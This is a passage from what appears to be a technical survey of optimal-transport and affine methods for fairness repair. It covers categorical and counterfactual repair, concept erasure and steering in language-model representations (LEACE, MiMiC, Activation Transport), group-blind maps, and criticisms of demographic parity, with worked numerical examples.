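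Another experiment measured how often a prediction stays the same when only the group label changes. Matching did best on three datasets, with 93.5% on Adult against 91.5% for the next best method. On the bank data, the penalty on average scores did better, with 97.8% against 97.2% for matching, although Kim and colleagues describe matching as consistently better.

Matching on features alone can pair people with different outcomes, so one variant penalizes such pairs. On the Adult dataset, at an acceptance gap of 0.054, it raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.0% and cut the gap in true-positive rates from 0.031 to 0.021. However, it also matches people whose features are further apart, which weakens the protection for subgroups.

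### Categorical features

The Gaussian map has no obvious meaning for a column such as occupation, because categories have no distances between them. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals using Compositional Data and Dirichlet Transport* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) first replaces each person's category with a list of probabilities, which a classifier predicts from the person's other features.

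Probabilities have to be positive and add up to 1, and an affine map could break both rules. The method therefore converts the d probabilities into d − 1 unrestricted coordinates built from logarithms of ratios, applies the Gaussian map under the assumption that these coordinates are normal in each group, and converts the result back. With two categories, the coordinate amounts to the log odds. If the log odds follow N(−1, 1) in group 0 and N(0, 1) in group 1, a person in group 0 with a probability of 27% moves to 50%. With more categories, the choice of coordinates affects the map, for the same reason that the choice of units does. If every probability is divided by that of one reference category, the map depends on which category is the reference. The isometric version avoids this by preserving a standard distance between lists of probabilities.

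The first step, converting categories to probabilities, is the weak one. The classifier never uses the person's actual category as an input, so two people who differ only in occupation receive the same probabilities. In a German credit dataset, the method converts the purpose of a loan (car, equipment or other) this way. For one person who had borrowed for a car, the simplest classifier gave 41% for a car and 42% for equipment, so converting back to the most probable category would change the purpose to equipment before any transport took place. A boosting model gave 61% for a car for the same loan.

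Adding these coordinates to the rest of the table also causes a technical problem if the classifier is plain multinomial logistic regression. The log ratios are then exact linear functions of the other features, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the analyst has to map the category separately or use a more flexible classifier.

### Counterfactually fair regression

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) returns to repairing scores, but with a causal aim. Their running example is predicting a student's grade. The student's ability V and group S both influence the coursework X, which influences the grade. Ability has the same distribution in every group. To form a counterfactual, they keep the student's ability, change the group and draw new coursework at random from the distribution for students of that ability in the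 new group. Each student therefore has a distribution of counterfactuals.

They prove that counterfactual fairness in this setting is equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability. Parity over the whole population is a weaker condition. Suppose ability V is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, and a model predicts V in group 1 and 1 − V in group 0. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but a student of ability 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0.

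The most accurate counterfactually fair predictor has the same form as the best predictor under parity, applied separately at each level of ability. Suppose the two groups are equally large and, at some level of ability, the best unconstrained predictions follow N(70, 4²) in group 0 and N(76, 2²) in group 1. The common target is then N(73, 3²). A student with 74 in group 0 and a student with 78 in group 1 are each one standard deviation above the mean for their group at that level, so both receive 76. Repair that conditions on a legitimate attribute works the same way, except that ability is not observed directly, whereas the attribute is.

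Because ability is continuous, the method divides it into intervals and matches ranks within each one. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few people. With the best interval width, unfairness shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people used for the repair. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the prediction error, so no other method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

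The guarantee is loose in practice. For two groups, predictions between −1 and 1, and a constant of 1 for how fast the predictions' distribution changes with ability, the bound on unfairness drops below the largest possible unfairness only at about 2.6 million people. The actual unfairness may be far smaller. With 10,000 people and the same constants, the method uses 15 intervals. A group that makes up 5% of the population then has about 33 members in each interval, and the method splits them into halves, as Chzhen and colleagues do.

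The method also assumes that ability is a known function of the features and the group. An analyst would have to estimate this function, and any group bias in the estimate passes into the repaired scores. The model requires ability to have the same distribution in every group, so if estimated ability is distributed differently across groups, either the estimate or the model is wrong.

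## 2023 to 2026: aligning groups inside language model representations

The features so far were named columns, such as income or a test score. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same maps to the unnamed numbers that a language model computes from a text. A model such as BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) or Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a series of layers. The final vector for the last token, or for a special token that stands for the whole text, represents the text. It has 768 numbers or more, and a simple classifier can use it to predict, for example, a person's profession from a short biography.

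The vector also contains information about gender. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict from such vectors whether a biography was about a man or a woman, and it was right 96.8% of the time. A profession classifier that uses the same vector can therefore treat men and women differently without receiving a gender label.

### When a linear classifier can learn the group

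Many classifiers built on these vectors are linear. Logistic regression, for instance, computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a cutoff. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can learn nothing about the group if and only if the groups have equal means. Learning nothing means that, for any convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

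If all groups share one mean, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under a convex loss. The average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the group mean. That prediction is the same for every group, so guessing it for everyone does at least as well as the predictor. If the means differ, the slope of the expected logistic regression loss with respect to the weights isn't zero at the best constant guess, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

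The theorem covers only the lowest achievable loss, so a linear rule chosen in some other way can still tell the groups apart. In the earlier example of a normal and a two-humped group with equal means, a single cutoff identified the group correctly 55% of the time. Equal means ensure that every linear model has the same average score in both groups, which is a much weaker condition than demographic parity.

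Many affine maps equalise the means, including one that sends everybody to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It whitens the data, removes the direction in which the whitened group means differ, and undoes the whitening. For two groups, write δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of everyone together. The formula then simplifies to

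r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The fraction measures how far x lies from the average along the direction that best separates the groups, and the map moves x back by that amount, parallel to the line between the two means. LEACE applies the same map to everyone, so it is a group-blind repair, and an analyst needs group labels only to estimate the map. Belrose and colleagues prove that this map minimises the change under every weighting of the features, so unlike the Gaussian map, LEACE doesn't depend on the features' units.

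A drawback of LEACE is that it gives everyone the same value in the direction it erases. With only one feature, this removes all variation. For the test scores N(50, 10²) and N(60, 5²) and equally large groups, LEACE gives everyone 55. In the two-feature example used to derive the transport map, it puts everyone on a single line. The group means then agree, but the new first feature has a standard deviation of 2.22 in group 0 and 1.62 in group 1, so 18% of group 0 and 11% of group 1 lie more than 2 above the mean. Erasing one direction usually matters far less when the representation has 768 dimensions instead of two.

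### From a shift to the Gaussian map

Singh and colleagues studied steering, which means changing a model's internal vectors to change its output. They looked for a map that moves only group 0 and changes it as little as possible while making it resemble group 1.

If only the means have to match, the map with the smallest average squared change adds μ₁ − μ₀ to every member of group 0. Matching the means requires an average change of μ₁ − μ₀, so the average squared change is at least ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖², and it equals that minimum only if every member changes by the same vector. Practitioners had already been adding such steering vectors to models, without a proof that this was the least disruptive way to match the means.

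If the covariances must match as well as the means, the affine map with the smallest average squared change is the Gaussian transport map. Any affine map that matches both has the form x ↦ μ₁ + M(x − μ₀), where M is one of the matrices Σ₁^(1/2) Q Σ₀^(−1/2) from the earlier comparison of maps. The average squared change is smallest when tr(MΣ₀) is largest. The singular value decomposition in Taşkesen's argument gives the Q that maximizes this trace, and with that Q, M = A.

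The argument holds for distributions of any shape, provided they have finite means and finite, invertible covariance matrices. By Gelbrich's bound, no map that matches the means and covariances, even a nonlinear one, changes the vectors less than the full map. In the two-feature example, the mean squared change is 5 for the shift and 6.25 for the full map.

Singh and colleagues end their proof by saying that the constraints alone determine the matrix and the objective is irrelevant. This is a slip, since the five maps compared earlier all satisfy the constraints and only the least-change requirement determines A. Their formula is still correct, and they call the method MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals.

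### Distances within and between groups

Gonen and Goldberg pointed out in 2019 that vectors can still cluster by gender when the group means are equal, so that a text's nearest neighbours mostly share its gender. Singh and colleagues measure this with the expected bias by neighbours, which compares the average squared distance between two random members of group 0 with the average squared distance between a random member of group 0 and a random member of group 1.

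They prove that the full map makes the two averages equal, whatever the distributions. For independent draws X and Y,

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr Σ_X + tr Σ_Y.

After the map, both groups have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, so the average squared distance is 2 tr Σ₁ in both cases.

This guarantee is limited because the formula contains only the means and total variances, so any map that makes those agree would satisfy it. For example, the earlier pair of groups with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 has zero bias by neighbours before any repair, yet a model can tell the two groups apart two times out of three. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an average over all pairs also reveals little about a text's closest neighbours.

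They therefore counted neighbours directly, using 1,000 random biographies. After the full map, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours were about someone of the same gender, which is close to chance because 52% of the biographies are about men. The full map reduced clustering by gender more than the shift did.

### Predicting professions from biographies

Singh and colleagues ran their main fairness test on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies, each with a gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicts the profession, and the measure is the true-positive-rate gap between men and women. For surgeons, for example, the gap is the difference between the shares of male and female surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. They take the root mean square of this gap over all professions.

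They represented each biography by a vector from BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2, and reduced the Llama 2 vectors to 768 dimensions by principal component analysis. They then used the map to move the men's vectors to the distribution of the women's, though the direction of the map made little difference in preliminary tests. They trained a logistic regression on the repaired vectors, and compared the shift and the full map with LEACE and with a post-processing method by Xian and colleagues (2023). Xian and colleagues' method adjusts the classifier's outputs by approximate transport, and it did not converge for Llama 2.

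| Method | BERT, gap | BERT, accuracy | GPT-2, gap | GPT-2, accuracy | Llama 2, gap | Llama 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% | 0.112 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Matching means (shift) | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

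The Gaussian map had the smallest gap for all three models. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for BERT, 1.6 for GPT-2 and 0.3 for Llama 2. The shift alone achieved most of the full map's reduction in the gap for GPT-2, but it did almost nothing for BERT and Llama 2, where nearly all the improvement came from the covariances. The results give one figure per setting, without margins of error, so small differences such as that between LEACE and the shift may be due to chance.

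Applying the map requires knowing which group a vector belongs to, but a user of such a system would often have only the text. Singh and colleagues therefore used the gender predicted by the 96.8% accurate network instead of the recorded gender. If the network misclassifies a man as a woman, his vector isn't moved, and if it misclassifies a woman as a man, her vector is moved when it shouldn't be. If these errors were random within both groups, about 6% of the original difference in means would remain. They probably aren't random, because the misclassified texts are those whose vectors already resemble the other group's.

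Retraining the classifier after the repair also affects the result. In their own test on the same dataset with BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier after the repair, so their figures are comparable to those for the refitted classifier.

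### Why alignment does not guarantee equal true-positive rates

Demographic parity compares all men with all women, while the true-positive rate compares men and women in the same profession. The two kinds of equality conflict when professions are unevenly divided between the genders. For a task with two classes, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if class and group are associated, no linear score that separates the classes on average can have equal group means both overall and within each class.

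Suppose that 30% of the women and 10% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and that a linear score averages 1 point higher for nurses than for others in both genders. Equalizing the overall mean scores of men and women then requires women's scores to average 0.2 lower than men's among both nurses and non-nurses, to offset the larger share of nurses among women. If male nurses average 1 and female nurses 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier recognises 84% of the male nurses and 73% of the female ones, so the alignment itself creates a true-positive-rate gap.

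The same conflict affects the full Gaussian map, since He and colleagues extend the result to complete independence. If vectors have the same distribution in both groups and still contain information about the class, their distributions must differ between the groups within at least one class. The smaller gaps on Bias in Bios are therefore an experimental finding and don't follow from the theory of the map.

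He and colleagues modify LEACE to remove the differences within classes instead. They estimate the covariance between the vector and the group separately in each class, then erase the one or two directions that these covariances define. An analyst needs the class and group labels to fit the map but not to apply it. The researchers tested the method only on images. In 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes, the groups remained distinguishable within classes after ordinary LEACE, in vectors from all four models tried.

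One test used 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one. The modified method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier loses under LEACE, and within each diagnosis it leaked about as much information about the tube as LEACE did. It doesn't make the overall means equal for images with and without a tube, so it can't ensure demographic parity.

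### Dialect and sentiment

In a second test, Singh and colleagues controlled how strongly group and outcome were associated. They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive or negative sentiment inferred from emojis. Each version of the data had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and of each sentiment. Across versions, the share of African-American English tweets that were positive rose from 50% to 95%, while the share in Standard American English fell from 50% to 5%. The classifier predicted sentiment from Llama 2 vectors, and the maps moved the Standard American English vectors towards the African-American English ones.

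| Positive share in African-American English | Gap, no repair | Gap, shift | Gap, full map | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% |

Without repair, the gap tripled as the skew grew. After repair, it stayed below about 0.05 until the most skewed setting, where it rose to 0.07 or 0.09. Singh and colleagues write that the repair removed the dependence on skew completely, but the results in the most skewed setting don't support that. Matching the covariances didn't help here, and shifting the means alone did slightly better in most settings.

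Accuracy fell sharply. In the most skewed setting it was 63.5% according to the paper's main text and 64.7% according to the appendix, which is the source of the table. The two also report different accuracies for the balanced setting, which the main text gives as 75.9% before repair and 75.1% after.

Much of the accuracy loss comes from the goal of parity rather than from the map. If the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, which would explain why accuracy without repair rises down the table, then 95% of the tweets in one dialect and 5% in the other are positive in the last row. A classifier that labels the same share of both dialects as positive can then be right at most 55% of the time, however well it judges sentiment. An accuracy of 63.5% is possible only if the shares differ by at least 17 points, so under this assumption the repaired vectors were still some way from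 parity.

### Toxic text

In the last experiment in *Representation Surgery*, the two groups are toxic and non-toxic text. Singh and colleagues estimated the maps from online comments with human toxicity labels. Each time GPT-2 generated a token, they applied the maps to its last-layer vector only if that vector was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one.

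| Method | Average worst toxicity | Share of toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no repair | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Matching means | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| Further training on non-toxic text (DAPT) | 0.27 | 9% | 30.3 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 4% | 27.1 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. The full map again did better than the shift, but specialised methods such as DExperts produced less toxic and more fluent text. The main advantage of the affine maps here is that they need no extra training or additional models.

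Singh and colleagues suggest that the shortfall arose partly because they fitted the maps to the vectors of complete sentences but applied them in the middle of sentences, where the distribution may differ. When they applied the full map to every vector, average worst toxicity fell to 0.17, the lowest of any method. But the model also became worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 22.6 to 54.0. A group-aware map does harm when it moves people or sentences already in the target group.

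### One map for each activation, layer by layer

A repair in the last layer does not change the earlier layers. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Activation Transport, which intervenes throughout the network. It gives each activation (one number in a layer's vector) its own affine map, because a model can have millions of activations and the maps must be estimated from a few hundred sentences. Like the diagonal map described earlier, it ignores correlations between activations.

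To fit a map, they sort the activation's values for each kind of text, pair the two lists in order, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the Gaussian ratio σ₁/σ₀ multiplied by the correlation between the sorted lists. This correlation is 1 if the two distributions have the same shape and slightly less otherwise. For the earlier normal and two-humped groups, the slope would be 0.97, compared with 1 for the Gaussian map.

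Changing one layer alters what the next layer receives, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier layers' maps in place. Belrose and colleagues had used the same layer-by-layer procedure in 2023 to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of a model. Activation Transport also has a strength setting between 0 and 1, and intermediate values give a partial repair. When the aim is to suppress something, the method by default leaves values outside the range of the fitting data unchanged.

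On 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, full transport cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% for Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and from 5.8% to 1.4% for Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Shifting only the means reduced toxicity about as much, to 0.5% and 1.4%. Matching the spread of each activation helped slightly on a test of truthfulness, where Llama 3 scored 25.5% without intervention, 32.9% with the mean shift and 33.2% with the affine maps.

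The clearest benefit of the affine maps was that they worked best at full strength. When Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 write about a chosen subject, such as football, the best strength was about 1 for the affine maps, as the theory predicts, and about 2.5 for the shift. None of their main experiments compared social groups.

### Matching clusters

Texts that express one concept can form several clusters, as can people in one social group. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) model each kind of text as a mixture of Gaussians. They compute an optimal transport plan, which specifies what share of each source cluster goes to each target cluster, and then average the Gaussian maps between clusters. The weights in this average depend on the plan and on how close the vector being mapped is to each source cluster.

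In principle, each pair of clusters has its own full Gaussian map. But Abdullaev and colleagues found estimates of large covariance matrices too noisy, so they assumed that every cluster is equally spread in all directions. This reduces each map to a shift. (Their printed formula for the Gaussian map contains the inverse of the correct matrix, but the method never uses that matrix.) The resulting shift varies smoothly from one region to another.

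They compared the method with the affine maps of Activation Transport on toxic prompts, again fitting layer by layer.

| Model | Toxic, no steering | Toxic, affine maps | Toxic, cluster shifts | MMLU, no steering | MMLU, affine maps | MMLU, cluster shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
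| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

All three models produced less toxic text with the cluster shifts, although the difference for Gemma 2 is about as large as the variation between runs. The cluster shifts also lowered MMLU scores somewhat more, especially for Gemma 2.

The plan between clusters accounts for their sizes, unlike Hoyos-Idrobo's local maps, but for social groups the averaging step undoes much of this benefit. Suppose both groups have clusters centred at 0 and 10, with 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 in the upper one. The plan sends two sevenths of group 0's upper cluster to the lower cluster. Because each vector receives the average of its possible shifts, the whole upper cluster moves down by 2.9, to 7.1. The group means then agree, but a cutoff of 6 still accepts 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Sending a random two sevenths of the cluster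 down would equalize the acceptance rates, but it would treat identical vectors differently.

### Replacing one concept by another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, set a different target. They don't try to match distributions at all, but the covariance between the vector and a label. Let Z₁ be 1 for texts that contain a source concept, such as toxicity, and 0 otherwise, and let Z₂ do the same for a target concept, such as helpfulness. The covariance of the vector with Z₁ is a vector c₁, which points from the overall mean towards the mean of the source texts, and c₂ does the same for the target. MidSteer is the affine map with the least squared change whose output has covariance c₂ with Z₁. For a single pair of concepts it works out as

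x + (c₂ − c₁) · (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁),

and if c₂ is zero this is LEACE. The map is the same for every text and moves vectors in one direction only. Gaintseva and colleagues contrast this with the map of Singh and colleagues, which they describe as relying on Gaussian assumptions, although its optimality needs none.

On Llama 2, using MidSteer to switch from toxicity to helpfulness lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the helpfulness score unchanged at 0.117. A reflection version of LEACE lowered the toxicity score to 0.344, and ordinary steering lowered it to 0.369. MidSteer's best result used five times the strength derived in its theorem, so the optimality proof doesn't cover it.

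MidSteer cannot replace repair when the two concepts are two groups that together make up the whole population. In that case c₂ = −c₁, and the map becomes a reflection that swaps the groups' positions instead of aligning them. For the test scores, with equally large groups, it sends x to 110 − x, so group 0 now averages 60, group 1 averages 50, and the order within each group is reversed. Gaintseva and colleagues show a version of this with images, where a reflection that turned horses into motorcycles also turned motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, fitted to data that contained many other things, left motorcycles unchanged.

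### Screening job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on deciding whom to interview, a different task from predicting a profession that somebody already has. Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

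They estimated directions for race and gender from a simple synthetic dataset and neutralised the candidates' differences along those directions in the model's internal vectors while it ran. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, with little loss in general performance. This supports repairing representations in hiring. Like LEACE, however, the repair acts on a few directions and leaves the rest of the covariances as they were, so the result does not show whether the full Gaussian map would do better.

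## 2023 to 2026: missing group labels, legitimate differences and the law

The Gaussian map needs each person's group when it is applied, and many organisations don't have this information. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, note that US lending rules bar creditors from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, except mainly to test compliance with fair lending rules, and that France does not record race or ethnicity even in its census. Official statistics are also becoming less complete. In December 2026 a US civil rights agency voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforce (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026).

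### One affine map for everyone

Without group labels, a repair must apply the same map to everyone. An invertible map cannot give two groups the same distribution if their original distributions differ, because undoing the map would give both groups the same original distribution. The Gaussian transport map is invertible, so it can't serve as a group-blind repair.

An affine map x ↦ Mx + b that discards information can sometimes do the job. It aligns two normal groups if

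M(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0 and M(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Mᵀ = 0.

If the covariances are equal, a group-blind affine map can align the groups by removing the direction between the means, as LEACE does. For the two groups with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, dropping either feature aligns them. In the first worked example with two features, the only group-blind affine map that aligns the groups gives everybody the same value. This is because the only combination with equal means is the second feature minus twice the first, and its variance is 17 in group 0 and 9 in group 1.

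### Zhou and Mareček's random map

Zhou and Mareček discard information by chance instead. Their feature takes finitely many values. Let P_i be the share of all people with value i, and let P_i⁰ and P_i¹ be the shares within the two groups. A transport plan γ moves a share γ_ij of the population from value i to value j, so someone at i lands on j with probability γ_ij/P_i. The difference between the groups' shares at j after the move is then

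Σ_i γ_ij V_i, where V_i = (P_i⁰ − P_i¹)/P_i.

The map aligns the groups if and only if this sum is zero for every j. The condition is linear in the plan γ, so they add it to the ordinary transport problem with an entropy penalty and solve the result with Dykstra's algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the plan to meet one constraint after another. A solution always exists, because giving everyone a random draw from the target distribution satisfies the condition. For a partial repair, they let each sum differ from zero by up to a chosen tolerance.

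The computation uses the group distributions but nobody's label. It can remove a lot of information, though. Suppose the two groups are equally large and scores fall into three bands:

| Band | Group 0 | Group 1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 50% | −0.86 |

The condition forces low and high scorers to receive the same mix of repaired values. The solution that preserves the overall distribution and minimizes the average absolute distance moved leaves the middle band in place and moves half of each outer band to the other end. Both groups then have 35% low, 30% middle and 35% high scores, but the repaired score no longer distinguishes the best applicants from the worst. A group-aware map would have kept everyone's rank within their group.

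The method also assumes that the people in the data are an unbiased sample of the population whose group distributions are known, for example from a census. This assumption will often fail for loan or job applicants, because they choose to apply. If the members of group 0 who apply are 45% low, 40% middle and 15% high, the same map leaves 40% of group 0 in the middle band, compared with 30% of group 1.

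Zhou and Mareček mapped 10,000 simulated exam scores to the same target distribution with and without the extra condition. Both versions gave the same overall result, but only the one with the condition closed the gap between the groups, and the gap shrank as they tightened the tolerance. They then tested random forests on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, repairing only features whose distributions differed between groups by more than 0.1 in total variation. They report that the repair reduced disparity about as much as Zemel and colleagues' method, with less variation between runs and a fairly small loss of accuracy. On Adult, the repair worked better for race than for sex. They traced this to years of education, which the forest relied on heavily and which differed between men and women by 0.07, too little to be repaired. The tightest tolerance they tried gave less stable results.

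These tests were easier than real use would be. Zhou and Mareček had no separate population statistics, so they computed V from the labelled data, and the tests did not challenge the sampling assumption. Their prediction step also weakens the guarantee. It splits each person into weighted copies, averages the model's predictions over the copies and applies a cutoff to the average. Alignment makes the copies' predictions match across groups, but the averages can still be distributed differently. If half of group 0 has an average of 1 and half has 0, while everyone in group 1 has 0.5, the copies can match perfectly, yet a cutoff of 0.4 accepts half of group 0 and all of group 1.

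### Why a guessed group is not enough

When group labels are missing, the repair fails if it uses the map for a group predicted from each person's other features. The prediction errors fall on people who resemble the other group, as with the biographies that the gender classifier got wrong, and the repair moves those people in the wrong direction.

If a feature follows N(0, 1) in group 0 and N(1, 1) in group 1, and the groups are equally large, the group-aware repair adds 0.5 to group 0 and subtracts 0.5 from group 1. The best guess of a person's group from this feature alone is group 0 below 0.5 and group 1 above it, which is right 69% of the time. If we use that guess to choose the shift, the group means end up at 0.19 and 0.81, which removes only 38% of the difference.

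In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove with counterexamples that a fair rule can fail when guessed groups replace the true ones. In one example, scores are uniform between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0.5 and 1 in the second. The best fair rule changes a score x to 0.75x + 0.25 in the first group and 1.5x − 0.5 in the second. The best guess assigns everyone above 0.5 to the second group. Applying the rule to the guessed groups puts 25% of the first group and 50% of the second above 0.625, compared with 37.5% and 75% before the adjustment, so the ratio is unchanged. It also reverses some rankings, since a score of 0.50 becomes 0.625 and a score of 0.55 becomes 0.325.

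Their other counterexample shows that making the predictions independent of the guessed group does not guarantee parity across the real groups either.

### FAUST-U: fair predictions that cannot see the group

Generali Lince and colleagues propose a method called FAUST, whose version for predictors that can't see the group is FAUST-U. It repairs predictions, not features. It builds on a 2024 result by Divol and Gaucher, who showed that the best fair predictor in this setting depends on only two numbers for each person. One is η(x), the best unconstrained prediction from the features. The other measures how strongly the features point to one group:

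Δ(x) = P(group + | x)/p₊ − P(group − | x)/p₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ is positive for features that are more common in group + and negative for features that are more common in group −. People with Δ = 0 have features that are equally common in both groups, and their predictions stay as they are.

Parity only requires the surplus of group + at some feature values to receive the same distribution of predictions as the surplus of group − at others. The method therefore pairs people with positive Δ with people with negative Δ by optimal transport. Let a pair have predictions h₁ and h₂ and sizes of Δ equal to d₁ and d₂. Under full parity both receive

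(d₂h₁ + d₁h₂)/(d₁ + d₂),

and the cost of the pairing is (h₁ − h₂)²/(d₁ + d₂). For example, if h₁ = 70 with d₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 50 with d₂ = 0.5, both get 55. The first person's prediction moves by 15 and the second's by 5. The one whose features reveal more about the group moves further, because fewer such people are needed to make up the same surplus, and so moving them adds less to the total error. If the features include the group itself, d becomes one over the group's share and the formula reduces to the barycentre of the two groups' scores.

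A decision maker who doesn't want full parity can add a penalty of strength λ on the remaining gap. If the penalty is the squared W₂ distance, both predictions in a pair move part of the way towards each other. With λ = 1, the pair above gets 60 and 53.3. If the penalty is total variation, the method merges a pair completely when its cost is at most λ and otherwise leaves both predictions unchanged. Generali Lince and colleagues connect the W₂ penalty to an egalitarian view, in which everyone shares the adjustment, and the total variation penalty to a sufficientarian view, which secures equality for as many people as λ allows and accepts the gap for the rest.

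FAUST-U needs group labels for fitting, because Δ is estimated from people whose group is known, but not when the model is used. On the law school and CRIME data, it matched or beat two earlier methods for predictors without access to the group label, and its W₂ version came close to the trade-off of the version with access. The W₂ version also did better than the total variation version when disparity was measured in total variation. Plugging in a guessed group did worse on CRIME than FairReg, one of the earlier methods. FAUST-U also ran up to 28 times faster than FairReg. It handles only two groups, depends on good estimates of η and Δ, and has no proven finite-sample error bound yet.

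### Three criticisms of parity

It is also debatable whether the repair should aim at parity. Xu and Strohmer, who developed the pseudo-barycentre repair, list three common criticisms of parity.

1. Parity lowers accuracy.
2. It can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that hires carelessly from one group in order to meet a quota will see those hires do badly, and may then take this as proof that the group is less able.
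3. It permits subset targeting. A firm can satisfy parity for a group as a whole while favouring or neglecting particular members of it.

Xu and Strohmer answer the first two but not the third. They reply to the first that their method gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy for any chosen level of disparity. They reply to the second that the barycentre keeps the order within each group, so the best fair rule picks the strongest candidates from every group. They call this proportional equality and trace the idea to Plato and Aristotle.

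The first reply establishes how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity, but the critic's complaint is that the decision maker shouldn't have to accept that loss. The second addresses careless selection but assumes that the score predicts performance about equally well in both groups. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.6 with later performance in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and a firm takes everyone more than one standard deviation above the mean of their own group. The people selected from group 1 will perform on average 0.92 standard deviations above their group's mean, and those from group 0 only 0.46 above theirs. The prophecy may therefore come true even though the firm made the best selection it could from each group.

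The affine repair does not address subset targeting. Kim and colleagues match people using the optimal map, which limits the gaps within subsets but does not eliminate them.

A related objection is that groups may differ in something a decision should take into account. If a job needs a degree and fewer members of one group have one, full alignment hides information the employer needs. Xu and Strohmer accept that no single condition defines fairness in every setting, and offer their tools to people who have already decided that parity suits their setting.

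### Repair among people who share an attribute

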